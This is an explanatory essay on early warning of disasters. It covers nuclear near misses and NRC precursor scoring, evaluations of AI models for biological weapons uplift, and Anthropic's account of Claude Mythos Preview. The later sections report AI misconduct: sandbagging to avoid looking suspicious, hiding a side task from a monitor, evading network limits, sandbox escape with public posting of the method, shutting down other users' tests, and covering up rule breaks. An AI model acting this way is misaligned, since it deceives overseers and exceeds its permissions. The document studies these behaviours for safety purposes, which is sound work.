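The difference in power was largely luck. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, initially at about 6% of the reactor's previous power. Davis-Besse had been running at 9% of full power, so this heat was around 0.5% of full power. At Three Mile Island it was nearly 6%, which gave the crew much less time to find its mistake.

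Later inspections showed that about half the fuel at Three Mile Island had melted. The thick concrete building around the reactor held in most of the radioactivity. The highest dose that anyone living nearby could have received was about 70 millirems, less than the local population typically gets from natural sources in a year. One projection was that the accident would eventually cause 0.7 extra cancer deaths among some 2 million people, which means roughly an even chance of none. The commission found that the main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental distress, and it estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.9 billion if the plant could be repaired.

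Other investigations blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the operators could have prevented the damage by leaving the pumps on, but it considered an accident like this "eventually inevitable" given their training, instructions and control room. Davis-Besse is good evidence for that view, because a crew at a different plant made the same mistake in response to the same misleading signal. Replacing the individual operators was therefore unlikely to help much.

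### Reading the memos after the accident

Dunn's memo looks prophetic partly because investigators searched for warnings of the accident, not for warnings about problems that never occurred. The result is hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it. In 1978, a manager at Babcock & Wilcox had to pick out Dunn's concern from many others without knowing which would matter.

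Even so, this warning deserved attention at the time. It described a mistake that operators had made, and people in separate organisations had reached similar conclusions. Acting on it would also have been cheap. If new instructions had cost $1 million and the accident $1.4 billion, the middle of the commission's estimates, the cost-loss rule would have justified sending them at any probability of an accident above about 0.07%. The danger of going solid raises that threshold somewhat, but it was a reason to answer the customer department's question quickly.

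### Scoring near misses

After the accident, the NRC set up a programme to examine near misses systematically. Plants must report certain faults and events, and NRC staff estimate how close each one came to damaging the reactor's core. They assess harmless and alarming events in the same way, without knowing what will happen next, which reduces hindsight bias.

For an event such as a power cut, the analysts ask how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and has two emergency generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power in time. The probability of core damage is

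0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004

or 4 in 100,000. If one generator was already broken when the power failed, the probability is

1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

or 2 in 1,000, which is 50 times higher. Both events would probably end with a generator running and no damage, so the outcome alone would not reveal how much more dangerous the second one was. The true risk is higher if the same bad fuel or the same flood could stop both generators.

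Sometimes equipment is broken for a while but nothing happens that requires it. The analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

increase in probability = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

A fault that raises the yearly risk from 5 to 25 in 100,000 and lasts three months adds 5 in 100,000.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets these thresholds:

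| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Category |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which counts towards the NRC's reports to Congress |

The lowest threshold is normally 1 in a million, but for events such as sudden shutdowns, the NRC uses the plant's own risk from a standard loss of cooling to the steam system if that is higher. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 carried a risk of 6 in a million, but it did not count as a precursor because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

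Even an event at the "significant" threshold would end without core damage 999 times out of 1,000, so the absence of damage is very weak evidence that the warning was wrong.

### The corroded reactor head

The Davis-Besse plant had another near miss in 2002. It had shut down in February to refuel and to inspect the nozzles that pass through the steel head of the reactor vessel. Three of them had cracked and were leaking. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* describes how workers were removing repair equipment from one of these three nozzles on 6 March when the nozzle, which solid steel should have held upright, tipped over and came to rest against its neighbour.

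Boric acid from the leaks had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel head. Reactor cooling water contains this acid because boron helps control the nuclear reaction. According to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest*, only a thin stainless steel lining was left to withstand the full pressure of the reactor. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004).

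If the lining had burst, water would have poured out of the reactor, and the emergency pumps would have had to replace it. Once their tanks were empty, they would have had to reuse the water that had collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. But the plant also had a design fault in its high-pressure pumps, and debris might have clogged the sump. The NRC therefore assessed all three problems together. To see why this matters, suppose there was a 3% chance of the lining bursting during the year and a 20% chance that the weakened cooling would then fail. The combined risk would be

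0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006

With sound pumps and a clear sump, the second figure might have been 1% and the combined risk only 0.0003. These inputs are invented, but the total with the faults present matches the official estimate. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the increase in the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

The official figure is much less certain than it looks. Before the shutdown, NRC staff had estimated that the cracked nozzles added between about 1 in a million and 1.3 in 10,000 to the plant's yearly risk, and the agency had let the plant run until February. The final figure was about 46 times the top of that range. The two are not strictly comparable, because the later one included the pumps and the sump, but the earlier one also left out the hole in the head, which nobody knew about. Such calculations combine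 the failures that analysts have thought of and are little help in estimating the risk from others.

The final analysis also came almost three years after the discovery, which is acceptable for learning how to run other plants but far too slow for deciding whether to shut this one down.

The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* described this type of corrosion as unforeseen. The US Department of Energy was fairly sympathetic to this view in *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. It contrasted Davis-Besse with the two space shuttle accidents, whose precursors seemed obvious in hindsight, and called the damaged head "more of a first-of-a-kind occurrence". But it added that this was truest for anyone who looked only at particular components in particular designs, as the NRC tended to do.

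In 1988 the NRC wrote to plants about boric acid corroding steel, although it had not expected so large a hole in a reactor head. GAO's report reproduces a picture that an NRC inspector at the plant saw in 2000, showing rust and boric acid on the head. The picture looks more alarming in hindsight than it would have then, but it was still a good reason to clean the head and look underneath, which would have cost little compared with the risk.

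### Recent results

The programme now finds few serious events. Plants submitted 165 reports in 2024, and NRC staff selected 24 for closer analysis, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Nine of these were precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth that had not appeared in any report. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators or their equipment. There were 16 generator precursors from 2022 to 2024, which ties the highest total for any three-year period since the programme began.

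There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. Hunter found no significant increase in any group and took this as a sign that the plants were managing risk well and that NRC oversight was still effective. The numbers are too small to be very reassuring, because with an average of about seven precursors a year, chance alone could produce anything from about 3 to 13 in a given year, and a gradual deterioration might take years to show up. The one significant trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors, could also be due to chance, because the NRC tested nine overlapping groups for trends.

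The number of precursors is also a poor measure of the total risk. Two of the 74, both of which began with a loss of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the calculated risk. A plant could prevent dozens of minor faults and still be less safe if it had one more event like those two.

The NRC reported in March 2026 that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in the 2025 fiscal year had met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which includes significant precursors. This finding covers only the events that came to light. In 2001, acid was already eating through the reactor head at Davis-Besse, but nobody had yet reported the hole.

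## Testing AI models for help with biological weapons

Before releasing a new model, AI companies try to find out whether someone could use it to make a biological weapon. They don't want to learn this from an actual attempt, so their testers use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed that developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, and for any tendency to use them, before deciding whether to continue training or release the model. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a tool than without it. The company called the study a step towards an "early warning system". Fifty biologists and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, half using only the internet and half also using GPT-4.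 On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study involved no laboratory work, and GPT-4 was far weaker than current models, so the study is now of interest mainly for its method.

### From a threat scenario to protections

A company starts with a threat scenario, which specifies who might misuse the model, what harm they would cause and how the model would help. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, defines two such scenarios for chemical and biological weapons in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's published report on what a model can do and how it was tested.

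| | Lower threshold (CB-1) | Higher threshold (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team |
| Type of weapon | Already known | New |
| What the model could do | Help significantly with making or obtaining the weapon and using it | Replace one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need |

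Testers then choose stand-in tasks. Some are written questions or long assignments that the model completes on a computer. In others, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive, or researchers run an uplift trial. Every stand-in leaves something out. A written question does not test whether anyone could carry out the answer, and a specialist will notice mistakes that would ruin a beginner's work. Testers therefore have to judge what score would indicate a real danger.

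To leave a margin of safety, the company should set its threshold below the score it considers dangerous. Suppose it thinks a model that scores 80% on the stand-in tasks would be dangerous. If scores could rise by 10 points before the next test, and the testers might be underestimating the model by 15 points, the company should act at

80 − 10 − 15 = 55%

Finally, the company decides in advance which protections the threshold requires. Twelve companies have published such policies since a summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found most of them vague. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%. The scores are for written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

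### Protections before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had given any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required these protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, saying the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

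The protections included filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related help. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around the filters. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. The weights are so large that copying them out at the limited speed would give security staff time to notice.

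This policy reverses the usual burden of proof. If a company restricts a model only after someone has shown it to be dangerous, a test too crude to settle the question leads to release without restrictions. Under Anthropic's rule, the same test leads to stronger protections, so the company has a reason to develop better tests. Frances Kelsey also put the burden of proof on the maker when she held up thalidomide, but she worked for the regulator, and the maker, Merrell, could not overrule her. Anthropic wrote its own rule, ran most of the tests and judged the results. It also lost less than Merrell did by failing to prove safety, because it could still sell the model.

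According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the protections while Sonnet 3.7 was its latest model, because it expected that a later model might need them. This early start allowed the company to respond almost immediately when the tests of Opus 4 proved inconclusive.

Blocking biology questions causes many false alarms, since nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about biology is harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology. If the remaining blocks cover everything dangerous, more than four in five of the earlier ones were unnecessary. The cost-loss rule can justify many false alarms when the feared loss is an epidemic, but not those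 that a better filter would avoid.

### A trial with 153 novices

Early uplift trials were mostly small and used written tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with such a trial, apparently leaving out OpenAI's 2024 study. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

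*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, with a harmless stand-in used instead. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

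| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI did not significantly change the share of people who completed the core tasks, which was the main result, but there were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and their higher success rate at this task narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

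The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and they chose the number of participants accordingly. So few people succeeded that the comparison became much less sensitive. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The margin of error on the main result extends to a 2.62-fold increase, or

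6.6% × 2.62 ≈ 17%

so the data are compatible with AI nearly tripling the number of novices who finish. They are also compatible with AI reducing it to under 2%.

The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into a single project.

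The null result is weak evidence that later models are safe. A model that made fewer mistakes could remove one of the main obstacles these novices faced, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case. A trial of this size also takes too long to serve as a check before release. This one ended in August 2025, and the results appeared almost six months later, when the companies already had newer models.

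The trial is more useful for interpreting faster tests. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but in the trial they gave beginners little measurable help in finishing the work. A company that relied only on written tests in 2025 to judge the danger from beginners would probably have overestimated it.

### Why failing a test proves little

Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. If a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and can involve better instructions,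 additional training, software tools or repeated attempts.

Their main example comes from hacking. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. A company with a threshold of 50% would have concluded from the first test that the model was at a tenth of the dangerous level, when the model could already far exceed that level. Hacking takes place entirely on a computer, so better tools can make an immediate difference. Laboratory work also requires equipment and practical skill, which may keep such gains smaller, but this does not apply to planning or design.

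Companies hope to see a precursor in time to act. Barnett and Thiergart draw three pictures of how this could turn out.

| Picture | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor in time | A test finds the precursor well before the dangerous ability appears | The company can add protections |
| Too close together | The dangerous ability follows the precursor before the next test | The company finds out too late |
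| No precursor | The dangerous ability appears without an earlier sign | There is no warning period |

If a company tests every three months and the precursor ability appears only two months before the hazardous one, there is a one-in-three chance that both appear between tests. Otherwise, the company gets one month's notice on average. Monthly tests would always catch that precursor in time, but no schedule would give warning if both abilities appeared together, which could happen if a new training method or a better way of using existing models improved both at once.

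Barnett and Thiergart criticize companies for relying on the first scenario without good evidence for it, but they do not estimate how likely each scenario is. Their criticism is fair to make of any company that treats the absence of a precursor as permission to continue, but it does not show that the warnings will fail.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Testers can sometimes train it to reveal an ability it is hiding, but they need examples of the task done well. They would have no such examples for a new kind of weapon, which is what Anthropic's higher threshold concerns.

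### What companies can reply

Companies can reply that they do not treat a model's failure on a test as proof that it is safe. Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached the lower threshold, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it has. It also runs many of its tests on a version of the model with the refusals removed, which gives its testers an advantage over ordinary attackers, who have to get past the protections first.

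Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests for misuse could work, because testers need to find only what attackers could find, not everything the model might be able to do. Testers can probably find more than amateurs, but a government with its own specialists might discover capabilities they miss. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, because attackers can then retrain the model. Even the version meant not to refuse still refused or underperformed in a small fraction of the tests, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

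Anthropic also tests several versions of a model during training, which shortens the interval between checks. That helps when a precursor and a dangerous ability are close together. If there is no precursor, the company has to rely on protections already in place. Anthropic has adopted some of these. For example, it restricted access to biological research that could be used for good or harm, even though it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the higher threshold. Such protections are the best answer to the third picture, as long as they work and the company accepts the false alarms.

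Protections also need checking after release. The research group SecureBio has begun running the same 542 biology prompts on many companies' models at regular intervals, because a model can respond differently on different days. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' results changed little between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. A test at launch would miss this improvement, and would also miss a similar rise in answers to dangerous prompts.

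Companies can also watch for misuse directly. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company acted voluntarily in all five cases it described. Such research may also have a peaceful purpose, as with the Soviet laboratories. This check, like the monitoring of drugs after approval, starts only once people are using the product.

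### The two thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic (2026) treats two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the same way. So the company now routinely applies protections at the lower threshold, and the difficult judgements are about whether a model has reached the higher one.

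Anthropic had classified Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold because the model had few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and too much confidence in its own plans, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Opus 5.5 still had several of these weaknesses. Specialists had rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

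Another exercise came closer to testing the ability that the higher threshold describes. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. These teams did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of them. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. However, five teams are too few to measure the difference between the two groups well, and matching an ordinary specialist is a lower standard than replacing a world-leading one.

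*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agreed that the model was probably below the higher threshold. Its main criticism was that this conclusion depended on subjective ratings by perhaps fewer than ten experts. Even if ten experts all failed to get world-class help from the model, more than a quarter of such experts could still get it, by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule for drug trials. The review also estimated that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model's score may have been too low. It found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check its conclusion about chemical and biological risks.

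Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. It is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology protections and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again judged the model below the higher threshold.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but doubted the method behind it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from exercises in which teams had 16 hours to complete a task with the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed poor judgement about which ideas were new and which details mattered.

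Mowshowitz worries that each model will look only a little better than the last, until one day someone finds a way around the remaining weaknesses and the danger rises suddenly. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he writes. He also asks what score would have put the model over the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell how close it came, and Anthropic has to decide what counts as too dangerous after seeing the results.

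Anthropic has also changed the wording of the threshold. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that a later version referred to help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and that Anthropic then replaced this with the current test of whether a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the latest change a clarification. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new wording leaves out other routes to a weapon. He also expects that the company would change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

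Revising a threshold can be sensible, as it was when NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after new evidence came in. But NIH was not selling the technology. When a company can change the threshold for a product it both tests and sells, outsiders need to see the old and new wording and how the latest model would have fared under each.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has reduced. Anthropic already applies extra protections in this middle range, but decides case by case. The weaknesses it listed for Mythos 5.1 would be a natural starting point for the warning levels. If the company tested each weakness separately and said in advance what it would do when a model overcame it, outsiders could track how many were left.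 This would give early warning if models overcome their weaknesses one at a time, but not if a single advance removes several at once.

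## Claude Mythos Preview as seen by its developer

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not make generally available, largely because it was skilled at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic's staff could study the model throughout its training, so they learned what it could do long before most outsiders did.

Early training results suggested the model would be far more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic normally let its staff use a new model as soon as routine tests allowed, but this time it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. Anthropic reports that the review found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and staff began using the model widely on 24 February. On 7 April, the company published a system card and offered the model to selected organisations that maintain important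 software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

### Hacking ability from general training

An attacker usually has to find a software flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would not allow. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but hardly ever exploited them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better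 than the older models.

Anthropic did not set out to teach the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which they say also help the model repair software. The precursor of the dangerous ability was therefore ordinary progress that every AI company wants. Someone searching the training programme for lessons in hacking, as inspectors in Iraq searched for centrifuges, could easily have missed this precursor.

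Standard tests could not measure the full extent of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic gave the model ten attempts at each of 35 puzzles, and it succeeded every time. Because the test cannot show how much better a stronger model would be, Anthropic no longer considers it informative for its leading models.

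The developer turned instead to searching for flaws that nobody had found before, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. But such searches have no top score or fixed difficulty, so they are a poor basis for comparing models or setting a threshold.

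When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. The limited release gave them more time, but only until another developer built a similar model.

### What a developer can examine during training

Versions of a model saved and tested during training can differ greatly. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, while the version that defenders received in April was much stronger, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some people compared only the early version with GPT-5.5 and concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating. Results from slow tests are especially likely to go out of date as training continues. Anthropic ran its lengthy biology trials on an earlier version and relied on quick automated tests to confirm that the final model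 had similar abilities.

Training records are another source of evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Anthropic used an older model to summarise several hundred thousand of these attempts. Researchers reviewed the summaries and found that Mythos Preview occasionally got around restrictions on its network access and downloaded data that made a task easier. It tried this in about 5 in every 10,000 attempts and succeeded in about 1. Researchers could also search the training data for phrases linked to unwanted behaviour, and they traced some of that behaviour to examples that had rewarded similar actions.

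Models also write working notes before they answer, and these can reveal a reason that the answer leaves out. In one test, Mythos Preview found the correct answers on the computer and used them to train several unfairly accurate solutions. It wrote in its notes that a near-perfect result "would look suspicious", and it submitted a less accurate solution. The score alone would not have revealed that the model had cheated and hidden it.

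The notes are an incomplete record, however. Anthropic instructed several models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read their notes. With plenty of room to reason, the older models mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt. Mythos Preview often left it out, and completed the side task undetected in 4 to 5% of cases. Anthropic also discloses a training incident that may have inadvertently affected how the model uses its notes.

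The developer can search the model's internal workings for what the notes omit. Researchers train a second program to separate the activity inside the model into patterns, then match each pattern to a concept by looking at the text that activates it. A pattern they labelled "strategic manipulation" became active as the model searched a computer for the files that would determine its score. Using related methods, Anthropic estimated that in about 29% of its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in those tests somewhat less reassuring.

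The patterns are hard to interpret. Anthropic flagged a training record when a pattern was stronger than in 99% of a reference set, so about 1% of ordinary records would be flagged for any given pattern. Many records were flagged for innocent reasons, such as a fictional character telling a lie. When researchers strengthened a pattern linked to unsafe code, the model often refused to continue, because the pattern seemed to represent disapproval of the act as well as the act. An active pattern can therefore help researchers decide what to investigate, but it is not enough to establish what the model will do.

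### Risk before release

Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview real work, often with more access and less supervision than earlier models had, because it was more reliable. They recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Some versions searched for passwords that staff had withheld. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test, it shut down every user's tests. During an exercise, another version followed instructions to break out of a sealed-off computer and emailed the researcher to report its success. It then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

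The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions appeared to break a rule and then cover it up. If something happens once in 100,000 interactions, the 3/*n* rule gives the number that reviewers would have to examine for a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

The interactions would also have to resemble real use. Anthropic later concluded that the review had included too few of the long working sessions where the worst behaviour tended to appear. The review did catch milder signs, such as false claims to have completed a step.

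Tests before release come too late to prevent harm of this kind, because the model is already working on real systems. Later in 2026, according to Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's testing. In both cases the developers were running the models without safeguards they use on public versions. Removing safeguards helps testers, as in the biology tests, but it also makes the test itself hazardous.

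Anthropic first used Claude Mythos Preview internally at least six weeks before announcing it. That gave the company time to detect a hazardous capability before a public release, but almost no time to detect one before it could cause harm during internal use, unless somebody had predicted the capability before the model existed.

### Forecasting from trends

Epoch AI, an American research group, combined about 15 hacking tests into a single index and fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, the same ability would have arrived in about November 2026, so a government that had planned to have its defences ready by then would have been about 7 months late.

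Anthropic found a similar jump with its own index, which combines hundreds of tests of general ability. Its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where the analysts divided the two periods. The range is wide partly because few tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Such an index detects a change of pace only after someone has built and tested the model responsible.

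METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. Over a year it would grow by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

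so if the best model can do 10-hour tasks today, its successor in a year's time should manage 100-hour tasks.

OpenAI has published a more basic measure, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in pretraining drives most other advances in AI. Pachocki released the company's figures so that developers could agree on limits using a shared scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that comparing companies' raw figures would mislead because Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces, which lowers the loss on each.

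The figures cover 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. This makes an enormous difference to lead time. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take

0.06 / 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years at the old rate

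0.06 / 0.156 ≈ 0.4 years at the new one

or about 5 months. A forecaster who had used the old rate in January 2026 would have expected years of warning that no longer existed by the spring.

### Whether smooth curves foretell particular skills

Even an accurate forecast of the loss would not show which skills a model with that loss would have. The table converts OpenAI's figures into the probability that a model typically gives to the actual next piece of text, assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

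| Loss | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The step from 40% to 47% gives no indication of mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at the next level but does not know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

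One reason for such surprises is that steady progress in a general skill can cause a sudden jump in tasks with many steps. Suppose that writing an exploit takes ten steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it will complete the exploit in

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

of attempts. At 97% a step, it will complete

0.97^10 ≈ 74%

These rates are invented, but the results are close to what Anthropic saw with Firefox. Someone who had tracked each step separately could have predicted the jump, but they would have needed to know in advance which steps an exploit requires and to suspect that this was the task to worry about.

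A model can also be far ahead in one skill without being obviously ahead in a closely related one. Epoch AI found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws but was unsure about its ability to find them. Serious flaws reported at 21 organisations ran 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

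Trends in software are also a poor guide to work that computers cannot check automatically. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. In its latest tests, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Neither a steep curve in coding nor a flat curve elsewhere therefore shows whether a model is about to become good at planning a new biological weapon.

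Trends are more useful for deciding when to test than what to test for. Developers can see a sudden fall in pretraining loss during training, and it is a good reason to test the model more widely before anyone inside the company uses it.

### Interests, blind spots and secrets

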